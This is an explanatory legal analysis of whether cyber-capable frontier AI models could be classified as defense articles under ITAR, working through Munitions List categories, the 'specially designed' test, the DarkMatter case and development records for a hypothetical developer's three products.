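# Keeping a cyber-capable AI model outside ITAR: options for a frontier developer and their limits

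## What ITAR controls and what a developer is trying to avoid

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), found at 22 CFR parts 120 to 130, are the United States' rules on exporting weapons, military technical information and military assistance. They are issued under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which authorises the President to control trade in "defense articles" and "defense services". The President has delegated most of that authority to the Secretary of State, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the rules.

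ITAR's coverage depends mainly on the US Munitions List, a catalogue in section 121.1 that ranges from firearms to spacecraft and includes software and information as well as hardware. The procedure for reading the list is in *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes* on eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. A company uses its item's general characteristics to find the right category, then checks whether a specific entry names or describes the item. If none does, the item may still fall under a catch-all paragraph for things that are "specially designed", a term the regulations define at length. If neither applies, the item is not on the list.

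An item that is not on the Munitions List usually falls under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. The EAR cover civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. Much of what they cover can be exported without a licence. So a developer that keeps its model off the Munitions List still faces export controls, though they are normally lighter.

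The question reached AI because some general models, called "cyber-capable" here, can now find and exploit software vulnerabilities at or near expert level. Park and Shih (April 2026), in *Margin of Safety #51*, a blog of the venture investor Forgepoint, asked whether Anthropic's Mythos model might fall under ITAR. They were responding to a colleague's remark that the launch had "ITAR written all over it", and they name no Munitions List entry that would cover the model. They also suggest that a developer could reduce the risk by helping likely targets patch their software before release. That may be good security practice, but it is a weak legal strategy because patching the targets' software does not change what the model is or does. At most, it would weaken a claim that the model gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, which is the test for one residual category of the list.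 Park and Shih are right that DDTC has the final word on classification.

### A developer with three products

The rules are easier to follow with a case in hand. Suppose that a company incorporated and based in the United States has trained one cyber-capable model. It runs the model on US servers, employs some researchers on work visas, and has customers in Europe and Asia. It offers three products:

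- Product A is a general assistant for the public, with safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking.
- Product B is the same model with fewer cyber restrictions, for defenders whom the company has vetted, such as banks and makers of security software.
- Product C is a version that the company has fine-tuned (trained further, on specialised material) for a US intelligence agency.

Products A and B have a real counterpart. Anthropic described its Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as its Fable 5, with some cybersecurity safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*. Product C is the most exposed of the three because its purpose and customer both point towards intelligence work, but that alone does not put it on the list.

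### The legal terms

A *defense article* is any item or technical data that the Munitions List designates. Product C would be a defense article if a list entry covered it. The definition excludes basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system, so a web page announcing what Product C is for would not be a defense article even if the product were.

*Technical data* is mainly information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. If Product C is a defense article, its fine-tuning recipe is a plausible example. The definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* also covers software "directly related" to a defense article and certain classified information. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in universities, so a lecture on how neural networks learn falls outside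 it. Model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are harder to classify because the ITAR definition of software mentions algorithms and application programs but does not expressly mention weights.

eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines a *defense service* to include assisting a foreign person to develop, maintain, operate or use a defense article. If Product C were a defense article, an engineer who taught an allied ministry's analysts to run it would be providing a defense service, even without transferring any files. Military training of foreign forces is also a defense service, whether or not it involves a listed article.

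In the simplest case, an *export* is sending a defense article out of the United States in any manner, such as by copying controlled weights to a server in Frankfurt. Performing a defense service for a foreign person is also an export, wherever it happens, under the definitions collected by CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade regulations.

A *deemed export* is the release of technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. If the company gives an engineer on a work visa access to controlled code in its San Francisco office, it has exported that code. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives a similar example and adds video calls about system design. The overview is useful for such examples but less precise about the test for whether an item is controlled. It suggests that the answer can depend on whether an AI function enhances combat capability. Plenty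 of unlisted software does that, and the test under the regulations is whether an entry on the U.S. Munitions List covers the item.

A *US person* is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers companies incorporated to do business in the United States and US government bodies. Everyone else is a *foreign person*. A green-card holder on the company's safety team is a US person, while a colleague on a temporary work visa is generally a foreign person. A German bank's US subsidiary is a US person, but each of its German employees is classified individually.

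Nationality matters more under ITAR than under the EAR because ITAR counts every citizenship a person has ever held. If a researcher grew up as a Chinese citizen, later became Canadian, and now works in California on a visa, releasing technical data to them is an export to both China and Canada under ITAR. The EAR counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, so the same release would be an export to Canada alone.

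### What ITAR status would cost

The first burden is registration with DDTC. Anyone in the business of making or exporting defense articles in the United States must register, and manufacturing a defense article even once is enough to trigger the requirement (eCFR). Manufacturers must register even if they never export. If Product C is a defense article, the company must register as soon as it builds the product, even if the only user is an agency in Virginia.

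The company also needs DDTC's permission before each export or defense service unless an exemption applies. It generally has to apply itself, since a foreign customer usually cannot obtain an export licence in its own name. This process is slow but workable for a component sold to one air force, but it would change the business of a company whose online model has foreign users signing up every minute. Park and Shih expect that ITAR status could confine a Mythos-class model to US persons, complicate access for foreign nationals even for defensive work, and force Anthropic to keep foreign employees away from the model and its development. That seems about right as an account of what would follow from listing, although licences could soften each of these effects.

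Licences would not help much with China. Section 126.1 of ITAR lists China among the countries for which it is US policy to deny approvals, and most ITAR exemptions are unavailable for those countries. The researcher's former citizenship matters so much because it subjects an application about an employee in California to the same policy as an export to Beijing.

Even after approving an export, the State Department may revoke, suspend or amend the licence without notice when it judges that national security or foreign policy calls for it. Such decisions are not subject to review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging a federal agency in court. A defense article also remains controlled after a company builds it into an unlisted product, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Putting a controlled module from Product C into Product A, the public assistant,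 could therefore bring Product A under ITAR too.

The main civil maximum for violating ITAR is $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so one unlicensed $10 million contract could bring a penalty of $20 million. The Department of State (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025, and it still applies in December 2026. Agencies normally raise such penalties each year for inflation, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data. For wilful violations, the Arms Export Control Act adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation. The State Department can also debar a violator, which shuts the company out of ITAR trade.

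### Three aims that people confuse

A developer might have any of three aims. It might want to keep the model off the Munitions List, so that ITAR does not apply to it. It might accept that the model is or could be a defense article, and try to ensure that no export takes place. Or it might want to export a controlled model with the government's permission. The available options serve different aims, and each leaves some problems unsolved.

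| Option | Aim it serves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or limiting cyber abilities | Keeping the model off the list | The status of any full-strength version the company retains |
| Keeping records of general-purpose development | Keeping the model off the list | Entries that do not use the "specially designed" test |
| Asking DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on whether ITAR or the EAR apply | Settling whether the model is on the list | The model itself; the answer may be unwelcome |
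| Limiting access to US persons in the United States | Avoiding an export | The model's status, and any duty to register |
| Hosting the model and keeping the weights on US servers | Avoiding an export of the weights | Answers and staff help that reach foreign persons |
| Publishing the weights | Placing the information in the public domain, outside "technical data" | Liability for releasing data that ITAR already controlled |
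| Vetting foreign customers | Supporting a request for permission | The customers' status as foreign persons |
| Obtaining a licence, agreement or exemption | Exporting with permission | The model's status as a defense article |

Mixing up the aims leads to practical mistakes. A company that restricts Product C to Americans might conclude that ITAR does not apply, but the restriction deals only with exports, and the company should still have registered. It might also assume that it can give Product B to a Dutch bank's security team because it has vetted the team thoroughly. The team is still foreign, so the company would need a licence if Product B were a defense article. A favourable ruling on Product A would not automatically cover Product C, which has different weights and a different history.

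### Planning and evasion

All of the options in the table can be lawful. A company may design a product to stay outside a control, as car makers design to meet emissions limits, and it may choose its customers and hosting with the rules in mind. ITAR also provides a procedure for asking how the list applies, which a company can use without registering first.

A company may not misdescribe the facts. If it asks DDTC to rule on Product C, calls it a general office assistant and leaves out the intelligence contract, that is a misstatement. The ruling would also be worth little, because DDTC decides each case partly on the history of design, development and use that the applicant supplies. The Arms Export Control Act makes it a crime to lie wilfully about a material fact, or to omit a required one, in a registration or licence application. The general federal law on false statements covers other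 dealings with the department. Writing "general-purpose" design memos after the fact would not help, because the exclusions that depend on a developer's intentions call for documents from the time of development.

Deliberately avoiding the facts does not protect a developer either. Where the "specially designed" test depends on what the developer knew, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and the government may infer that awareness from the avoidance. The same caution makes sense with customers. If the company sells Product B to a newly formed Delaware firm despite strong signs that a foreign military is behind it, the Delaware address offers little protection. A company that discovers a past mistake can disclose it voluntarily, which DDTC strongly encourages.

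### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the State Department is not known to have publicly ruled that a general-purpose frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a defense article. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, acting under the EAR, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that the controls were being lifted.

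Commerce has no export-control entry in force specifically for model weights. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but Commerce never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. Using export controls against AI companies still has support in government. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, lists ITAR among the authorities that may be relevant to advanced models but does not argue that it covers any particular model.

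The lack of a public ruling is only modest evidence that frontier models are outside ITAR. DDTC may never have had to decide the question, or it may have dealt with a specialised model in private, since the Arms Export Control Act generally requires the State Department to withhold information about licence applications. The lack of a ruling is somewhat reassuring for Products A and B, but much less so for Product C, which is built for an intelligence customer.

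## Which Munitions List entries could cover a cyber-capable model

To classify each of the three products, a lawyer has to follow the order of review in eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. The lawyer uses the product's general characteristics to find a category on the list, then looks in that category for an entry that matches the product's particular functions. If the entry uses the phrase "specially designed", the lawyer also checks whether the product qualifies for an exclusion from that test. If a product fits both an entry that enumerates it and a "specially designed" catch-all, it goes under the entry that enumerates it.

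The most relevant entries for software that can break into computers are in Category XI, which covers military electronics, and Category XIII, which includes information security and codebreaking. Some of these entries depend on what the developer built the item for, so good records showing a general purpose can help keep a model outside ITAR. Such records help much less with entries that depend only on what the item is or does.

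### Intelligence software

Category XI(b) is the closest fit, and the government has already applied it to hacking systems. In the text on eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, it covers electronic systems, equipment or software that meet all of these conditions:

- No other entry enumerates the item.
- The item is "specially designed for intelligence purposes".
- The item collects, surveys, monitors or exploits the electromagnetic spectrum, or analyses and produces information from it, "regardless of transmission medium".

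The entry also extends to items for "counteracting such activities", which matters for Product B, the version for vetted defenders.

ITAR's definition of software does not mention weights, but this probably does not help a developer much. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) quotes ITAR's definition of a system, which includes software and equipment that "operate together to perform a function". A model running on servers, with code that lets it issue commands and read the results, easily fits that definition. A file of weights alone is harder to classify as a system, but it could still count as technical data under paragraph XI(d) if it relates directly to a controlled system.

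The reference to the electromagnetic spectrum gives the developer a better argument. The phrase suggests radio interception, and the entry describes exploiting the spectrum, whereas a hacker exploits a flaw in a program. A model that reads source code from a disk and reports a programming error is not collecting anything from the spectrum in any ordinary sense. But data crosses networks as electrical, optical or radio signals, and the words "regardless of transmission medium" make it hard to argue that only radio counts. A model that enters a remote computer and copies its owner's messages is much closer to what the entry describes than one that reviews code.

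The government took the wider view in the DarkMatter case. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former members of the US military, worked for DarkMatter, a United Arab Emirates company that served the Emirati government. According to the Justice Department's *Information*, the document that charged them, Baier arranged to buy an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that gave remote access to certain smartphones without any click by the owner. The three men used it to build KARMA, a "remote computer exploitation system for foreign intelligence gathering purposes". When a software update fixed the flaw, they obtained another exploit and built KARMA 2.

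Prosecutors cited XI(b) and XI(d), and the men admitted that at least one of their hacking systems was a defense article. The State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Baier likewise applied XI(b) to "zero-click" systems built to reach tens of millions of devices. DDTC had earlier licensed an American company, CyberPoint, to provide hacking services to the same government, so this was not a sudden change of position.

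The case is good evidence of how the government reads the entry, but no court tested that reading. The men settled with prosecutors, and Baier settled with the State Department without admitting or denying its allegations. The charging letter repeats the entry's words about the spectrum but does not explain how breaking into a phone satisfies them. The case was also the first in which the Justice Department charged hacking as an ITAR violation, according to an article quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Prosecuting Project Raven*.

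The charges also help developers because they treat the finished covert hacking systems as defense articles, rather than the purchased exploits the men used to build them. By analogy, a general model might be an ingredient that an agency later builds into something controlled. The analogy is imperfect, because a model that can plan and carry out an intrusion by itself is closer to a finished system than a single exploit is.

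The remaining condition, the purpose of the design, probably decides most cases. KARMA's only purpose was espionage. A general model also writes letters and debugs payroll software, and its usefulness to a spy agency does not show that its developer specially designed it for spying. The argument for coverage is stronger if the developer trained a version on intelligence tasks or built tools around it for breaking into targets and extracting their data.

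Commerce's rules support a distinction based on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added entries to the EAR for systems and software that generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", roughly code that gets past a device's defences. Those entries would make little sense if every hacking tool were already on the Munitions List. However, the bureau said that the rule moved nothing out of ITAR and that certain software specially designed for intelligence purposes remained under ITAR.

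The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) make a similar distinction. BIS treats unpublished exploits that a machine can run as EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but have no specific entry on its control list, but warns that "military offensive cyberspace exploits" may be defense articles under Category XI. The warning is hard to turn into a test because Category XI does not use that phrase and BIS did not identify a paragraph. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) more categorically places AI tools developed for offensive cyberwarfare in Category XI. That works as a rule of thumb for a purpose-built tool, but the entries do not use the term "cyberwarfare", so a lawyer would still need to find a paragraph whose conditions the tool meets.

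The words "counteracting such activities" create a separate problem for defensive products. A reading that favours the government could cover a tool specially designed to stop foreign intelligence services from collecting data, even if only banks use it. Without limits, the words would also cover firewalls. BIS describes threat-detection tools as commercial products outside even its own entry for network surveillance systems, which suggests that the government does not apply ITAR to ordinary cyber defence. It would be harder to argue that ITAR does not cover a version of Product B built to protect one agency from foreign signals intelligence.

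The current wording of XI(b) is temporary, but the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it in August to August 30, 2028. The text due to replace it leaves out "software" and the words about analysing and producing information. The State Department has kept the broader wording in force since 2015 so that exporters do not read the entry as excluding intelligence-analytics software. A version of Product C that only sorted intercepted messages, without hacking anything, could therefore still fall under XI(b).

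### Electronic warfare and command systems

Category XI(a)(4)(iii)(B) covers electronic warfare systems and equipment that "otherwise hinder the reception, operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics". The clause does not contain the words "specially designed", so a developer cannot rely on that test's exclusions. Read literally, the clause appears to cover a model that can shut down the servers of an adversary's power company, because doing so would hinder the operation of the adversary's electronics.

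The surrounding text, however, is fairly good evidence that the clause concerns interference with signals and sensors and does not extend to every program that can crash a computer. The paragraph's heading limits it to "Electronic Combat (i.e., Electronic Warfare)". The word "otherwise" follows a clause about feeding false signals into radars and radio receivers, and the examples in the attached note are electronic attack, countermeasures and jamming. The paragraph also refers to "systems and equipment", whereas XI(b) lists software separately, although a system can include software. None of these points is decisive alone.

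The clause took its present form in September 2025, when the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) split one sentence into clauses (A) and (B) and moved the examples into a note, for clarity. Nothing in the department's explanation suggests that it meant to bring in hacking. In the same revision, the department excluded equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing, because it feared that the entry's broad description of counter-jamming equipment would hold back civil navigation. That is some warning to developers, because the department evidently thought that the old wording could reach civil products, and cyber tools have no such exclusion.

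Category XI(a)(5) covers command, control and communications systems with certain features. For an AI agent, the most relevant feature is being specially designed to "integrate, incorporate, network, or employ" defense articles. If a military customer connects a model to its weapons through a general-purpose interface, the model can "employ" them in the everyday sense, but the developer did not specially design it to do so. A version that the developer had tuned and equipped to run a group of jammers would be much more likely to fall under this entry.

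This part of XI(a)(5) applies only if the defense articles being connected come from paragraphs that do not use the term "specially designed". Jammers under the electronic warfare clause qualify, but hacking systems under XI(b) do not. Software that coordinates a fleet of XI(b) hacking tools is therefore not covered here, although it may well fall under XI(b) itself.

Another part of XI(a)(5) covers systems that transmit signals "specially designed to elude electromagnetic detection". This makes more sense as a control on hard-to-detect radio than as one on malicious software. Malicious software often hides its traffic among ordinary web requests, which conceals the meaning of the traffic from network monitors but leaves the signal itself easy to detect.

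### Codebreaking software

Category XIII(b)(3) covers "military or intelligence cryptanalytic" systems and software. Cryptanalysis means defeating encryption without the key. The entry has no "specially designed" test and does not explain what makes software "military or intelligence". The phrase could refer to the purpose the software was designed for, the customer, or a level of performance that only armed forces and spy agencies need.

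The performance reading might cover a model that broke a cipher in military use, whatever its developer intended. That reading is possible, but it is an odd way to interpret the words "military or intelligence", since the drafters could have set a performance level and did not. The Commerce list also has an entry, 5A004, for equipment that defeats, weakens or bypasses information security. Some codebreaking products therefore belong under the EAR, and "military or intelligence" is the natural basis for distinguishing them from those under ITAR.

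Most hacking does not involve cryptanalysis. An intruder who takes over a phone, for example, can read messages after the phone decrypts them, without breaking the cipher. A model's skill at finding software flaws is therefore little evidence of whether XIII(b)(3) covers it, and a developer should assess its codebreaking separately. If an agency commissioned Product C to attack foreign ciphers, XIII(b)(3) would likely cover it under any of the readings. XIII(b)(3) would then take priority over XI(b), which covers only items not enumerated elsewhere.

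The neighbouring entry, XIII(b)(4), covers certain approved systems that move data between security domains, "including all previous or derived versions". XIII(b)(3) does not include that phrase. This omission supports treating Product C and its underlying general model as separate items, so controlling Product C would not automatically control the model.

### Classified material

The entries for classified items can cover a model even if its purpose is harmless. Category XI(c)(19) covers any part, component, accessory, attachment, equipment or system that is classified, that contains certain classified software, or that "is being developed using classified information". If an agency supplies secret reports to fine-tune Product C, the last criterion seems to describe the work exactly.

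A developer has some replies, but they are not strong enough to rely on. A complete language model looks out of place in paragraph (c), which is headed as a list of parts, components and associated equipment, and in Category XI, which concerns military electronics. The developer could also argue from the present tense that the control ends when development does. But the paragraph names systems as well as parts, and Category XVII covers classified articles that no other category enumerates. A company that handles classified training data will also have security obligations apart from export law.

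When an agency runs an unclassified model on a classified network, its analysts may enter classified information into it. If nothing they enter is used to train the model, the developer has not used classified information to develop it.

Government testing can create the same risk for ordinary products. Suppose government specialists examine Product A before its release and give the company a classified account of an attack the product can carry out. If engineers use that account to retrain the model, Product A would arguably have been developed using classified information. Frontier developers already show models to the government before release. Mayer Brown (2026) describes one developer that previewed its next generation of models in June and, at the government's request, started the release with a small group of trusted partners. Keeping classified findings away from the teams that train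 the public model would be an easy precaution.

Category XIII has a parallel paragraph, XIII(f), but it applies only to articles that the category already enumerates, so it adds little for a model that is not codebreaking or other listed security software. Category XI also covers some developmental electronics that the Defense Department funds, but this coverage depends on the funding contract, not on hacking ability.

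### What the list's silence on AI settles

Categories XI and XIII do not name AI models, model weights or hacking tools, and no other entry on the list is known to do so. The 2025 revisions and the August 2026 rule on XI(b) did not add such an entry. A model is therefore not a defense article merely because it is an AI model, took a certain amount of computing power to train, or scored well on a hacking test.

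The Munitions List does not name cyber-capable AI models, but an entry could still cover one, because most entries describe items by function or purpose. KARMA was not named on the list either.

The State Department can also write an entry around capability. Its 2025 revision added uncrewed underwater vessels, with a weight threshold of 3,000 pounds. Commenters objected that the entry would cover vessels used for ocean research and in the oil and gas industry, including some of Kongsberg's HUGIN models. The department agreed that some had civil uses but kept the entry, reasoning that buyers could easily turn vessels of that size into weapons or weapon carriers. A future entry for AI models could work similarly, with a measure of hacking performance in place of weight.

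### Intended use and equivalent performance

Under a note in eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the intended military or civilian use of an article after its export, "by itself, is not a factor" in whether ITAR covers it. A contract that limits Product C to defending hospitals would not take it off the list. Selling Product A to a foreign army that wants to draft travel orders would not put it on the list. The same is true if the army plans to use it for hacking, though other export controls may then apply.

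The note is consistent with the purpose test in XI(b) because it concerns what a buyer intends to do with the product, whereas the test concerns why the developer gave the product its properties. But if the first customer for a new version is an intelligence agency that also wrote the specification, the agency's planned use is good evidence of the purpose of the design. The words "by itself" in the note allow for such evidence.

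Under the same regulation, the State Department may also designate an article that "provides the equivalent performance capabilities" of one on the list, even if the article does not meet an entry's own criteria. Suppose Product B, given a phone's number and an hour, could do what KARMA did. DDTC could find equivalent performance even if the company had concluded from the order of review that XI(b) does not apply because it never designed the model for intelligence purposes.

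The reach of this rule is probably the largest uncertainty for a general model. Applying it literally to XI(b) would nearly erase that entry's intelligence-purpose requirement and would cover commercial intrusion tools that Commerce already controls. The regulation also protects some articles that qualify for an exclusion from the "specially designed" test. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but they do not remove the State Department's power. The department can separately use the residual Category XXI to add an item that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

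### Where the three products stand

The June 2026 letter restricting Anthropic's models is further evidence that Products A and B are off the Munitions List. Mayer Brown explains that the letter claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act, which is Commerce's statute. The State Department wrote in its 2025 revision that items on the Munitions List are not subject to the EAR unless ITAR specifically provides for it. Commerce must therefore have assumed that the models were off the list, and one of them, Mythos 5, closely resembles Product B. That assumption does not bind DDTC, which may not have studied the question, but the government would find it awkward to reverse.

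Product B's position outside ITAR is still less secure than Product A's. Neither has an intelligence purpose, but Product B has fewer restrictions, so a reviewer can see the full range of its hacking abilities and more easily support a finding of equivalent performance.

Whether Product C is covered depends on its task. XI(b) probably applies if the agency wants it to enter foreign devices or analyse intercepted communications. If the task is helping with staff rosters, the customer's identity is not enough to bring the product under that entry.

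The table assumes no classified information went into developing Products A and B. "Strong" means the opposite result would require a strained reading of the text, and "weak" means a ruling could easily go either way.

| Entry | Product A: public assistant | Product B: vetted defenders | Product C: intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| XI(b), intelligence software | Outside (strong) | Probably outside (moderate) | Probably covered if it collects or analyses communications (strong); probably outside if it does office work (moderate) |
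| XI(a)(4)(iii)(B), electronic warfare | Outside (strong) | Probably outside (moderate) | Uncertain if built to disable an adversary's systems (weak); otherwise outside (moderate) |
| XI(a)(5), command and control | Outside (strong) | Outside (strong) | Outside unless built to run listed weapons or equipment (moderate) |
| XIII(b)(3), codebreaking | Outside (strong) | Probably outside (moderate) | Covered if built to break ciphers for the agency (strong); otherwise probably outside (moderate) |
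| XI(c)(19), classified items | Outside (strong) | Outside (strong) | Probably covered if fine-tuned on classified data (moderate) |
| XIII(f), classified Category XIII items | Outside (strong) | Outside (strong) | Covered only if another Category XIII entry applies and the work is classified (strong) |

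## Development records, defense funding and the specially designed test

Product C probably falls under Category XI(b), the entry for intelligence software, but this depends on whether it is "specially designed" as ITAR defines the term. That test depends partly on the product's properties, partly on the developer's knowledge, and partly on whether the developer kept the right records.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the term in *Specially designed* (section 120.41 of ITAR). Paragraph (a) sets out which products qualify, and paragraph (b) excludes some of them.

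### What paragraph (a) catches

Paragraph (a)(1) covers a physical product or software that, "as a result of development", has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the functions or performance described in the relevant list entry. The regulation's example is an underwater vehicle designed to dock with a submarine and carry divers.

The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), which introduced the definition of "specially designed", explains that someone must have done something during development to make the product achieve a controlled function, and that merely being capable of the function is not enough. This helps a developer whose model became good at finding software flaws as a by-product of learning to program, but it helps less if engineers rewarded the model during training for breaking into test machines. Even then, XI(b)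 requires a design "for intelligence purposes", and training a model to find flaws so that banks can patch them does not obviously meet that condition.

But the test covers capability as well as intent. When a commenter asked for a neighbouring entry to address capability as well as design, the Department of State replied in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) that the definition already covered capability. A reviewer who sees a model break into phones could therefore give more weight to the model's properties than to its developer's plans.

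Paragraph (a)(2) is much broader. It covers software, and the pieces and add-ons of larger products, if they are "for use in or with a defense article". If an agency connects Product A to a controlled surveillance system, Product A arguably fits those words. That alone would not put it on the Munitions List, because a list entry must also describe it. The Department of State acknowledged in 2013 that (a)(2) would cover more than it intended, and relied on paragraph (b), the second half of the definition, to correct this.

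### The five releases

Only one release has to apply.

| Release | What it lets out | Value to a model developer |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Items that a commodity jurisdiction determination has placed under the EAR | High, but the developer needs the ruling first |
| (b)(2) | Screws, washers, springs, wire and similar small parts | None |
| (b)(3) | Items equivalent to one used in or with an unlisted product that is or was in production | Some, for a commercial model that a military customer uses unchanged |
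| (b)(4) | Items developed with knowledge that they are for use with both listed defense articles and unlisted products | Good for a model planned for civil and military customers |
| (b)(5) | General-purpose items developed with no knowledge of use with a particular product or type of product | Good for a model planned without any particular equipment in mind |

Release (b)(3) does not depend on the developer's original intentions. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) illustrate the Commerce Department's nearly identical rule with a fuel pump from a civil aircraft. The pump keeps the release if a manufacturer reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but loses the release if the manufacturer uses stronger materials so that the pump works at higher pressure. Fine-tuning a model to hack better resembles the change in materials.

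The difference between (b)(4) and (b)(5) matters once a developer has military customers. A company that knows, while training a model, that the Army will connect it to a particular jamming system can no longer easily claim (b)(5), which requires having no particular use in mind. The company may still qualify for (b)(4) if it also planned for the model to run with ordinary commercial equipment. It should record its military and civil plans together, because leaving out the military ones would weaken its (b)(4) argument, which is the better one.

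### Whether the releases reach intelligence software

It is unsettled whether a developer can use these releases to keep a model out of XI(b). The State Department is not known to have publicly applied them to that entry, and the regulations can be read two ways.

On the broad reading, all software can qualify for the exclusions in paragraph (b), which lists "software" without limiting it to software for a larger machine. Under the order of review in the eCFR, the reader turns to the exclusions whenever an entry contains "specially designed", as XI(b) does. The Department of State also wrote in 2013 that an exporter whose product meets (a)(1) must then check all five exclusions.

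Other passages of the same 2013 document suggest the narrow reading, on which the releases exist for "catch-all" entries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Form, fit, function, performance capability, equivalent, enumerated, and catch-all control* defines a catch-all as a control on unspecified parts, components, accessories or attachments specially designed for an enumerated item. XI(b) does not fit that definition well, since it describes whole systems, equipment and software by function.

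The narrow reading is stronger for a complete system than for software alone, because paragraph (b) does not mention complete systems. ITAR's definitions, as CustomsMobile reprints them, treat a system ready for use as an "end-item". Under its own version of the rule, BIS treats (a)(1) as the entire test for end-items. A model that the company delivers with servers and hacking tools may therefore be ineligible for a release, even if the model alone is eligible.

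Under the broad reading, the developer of a program that sorts intercepted messages could also call it general-purpose under (b)(5) because it can run on any server, even if only spy agencies would ever buy it. The State Department has deliberately kept such analytics software within XI(b), and it is unlikely to accept a reading that releases nearly all of it.

The State Department's 2014 comments do not settle the matter. Several commenters worried that XI(b) would cover spectrum analysers, common instruments for measuring radio signals. The department answered that XI(b) covers any electronic equipment that is specially designed for intelligence purposes and performs the listed functions, and told exporters who were unsure to ask for a ruling. It also dropped a proposed note to XI(b) after a commenter asked what "intelligence services" meant, because the note had caused more confusion than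 it resolved.

The broad reading follows the text more closely for a model supplied as software, but a developer should not base its business on it. The safer argument is that (a)(1) never covered the model because nobody developed it for intelligence purposes, with (b)(4) or (b)(5) as a fallback. Much the same records support both arguments.

### Which records count

A developer can use the releases in (b)(4) and (b)(5) only if documents from the time of development establish the elements of the release "in their totality". The Code of Federal Regulations lists concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts as examples. An argument under (a)(1) does not legally require such documents, but without them it is hard to prove what engineers were trying to do.

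An AI company's closest equivalent to a concept design is a requirements document. For Product B, it might require the model to find memory errors in banking software and write patches, and list banks, hospitals and military network defenders among the expected users.

Training objectives show whether the engineers followed the plan in the requirements document. Records that they rewarded the model for confirming a flaw and producing a working fix support a defensive purpose. A requirements document about banks would not be very persuasive if they instead rewarded the model for staying hidden on a target's network and copying messages.

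The company should record in its evaluation plans why it is running each test and what it will do with the result. Marketing drafts and lists of prospective customers are useful because they show whom the company expected to serve while it was building the model.

Later sales matter less than what the developer planned during development. BIS says that an item's first use and main market are irrelevant to the equivalent releases in the EAR, because a developer meets their conditions during development. In 2013 the Department of State likewise confirmed that neither a first sale to military users nor predominant use by them makes an item specially designed. A company that planned a model for all customers can therefore still claim a release if the Air Force turns out to be the first buyer. If the company built the model for one agency, many later civilian sales do not make up for the missing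 plan.

The company needs new records for some updates, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* counts modifying an existing design as development. A new version that changes a product's basic performance or capability is in development again, but one that only improves reliability is not. These rules are written for physical goods and mention assembly lines, so they fit software only by analogy. The Department of State addressed upgrades after a commenter warned that a manufacturer could design a weaker product first and improve it once production had begun. A developer that released a modest model and added strong hacking skills in an update should expect the same objection and keep separate records for the update.

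A company that adapts someone else's model may not know why the original developer made it. It cannot rely on the releases that depend on development history until it obtains the original documents. According to the 2013 rule, a developer can tell other exporters that (b)(4) applies, so a company licensing a model could ask for a written statement and copies of the supporting records.

### The parallel in Category XII

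The State Department spells out a purpose test in Category XII, which covers lasers, imaging and guidance equipment. Some entries cover equipment specially designed for a "military end user", which includes armed forces and government intelligence organisations. Under a note in the eCFR, a system is outside those entries if its maker developed it knowing that both military and non-military users would use it, or with no particular user in mind.

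Suppose a company makes infrared goggles for soldiers and wildlife rangers. If it classifies the goggles itself, documents from the time of development must establish that it had both groups in mind. If it asks for a commodity jurisdiction determination, the government may also use information from after development. A company that lost its development documents could cite years of sales to park services, but the government could also rely on later evidence that rangers were never a serious market.

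The note does not apply to Category XI, but it is a sensible guide to the evidence a model developer should keep. In any formal ruling, DDTC considers how a product has been used as well as how it was designed, so Product B's developer should expect DDTC to compare the original plans for the product with what customers later did with it.

The note also gives some support to the narrow reading of the releases, because it covers "a system or end item" and paragraph (b) of the general definition does not. The State Department evidently thought complete systems needed their own exclusion in Category XII, but it wrote no equivalent for XI(b).

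### Electronics that the Defense Department pays for

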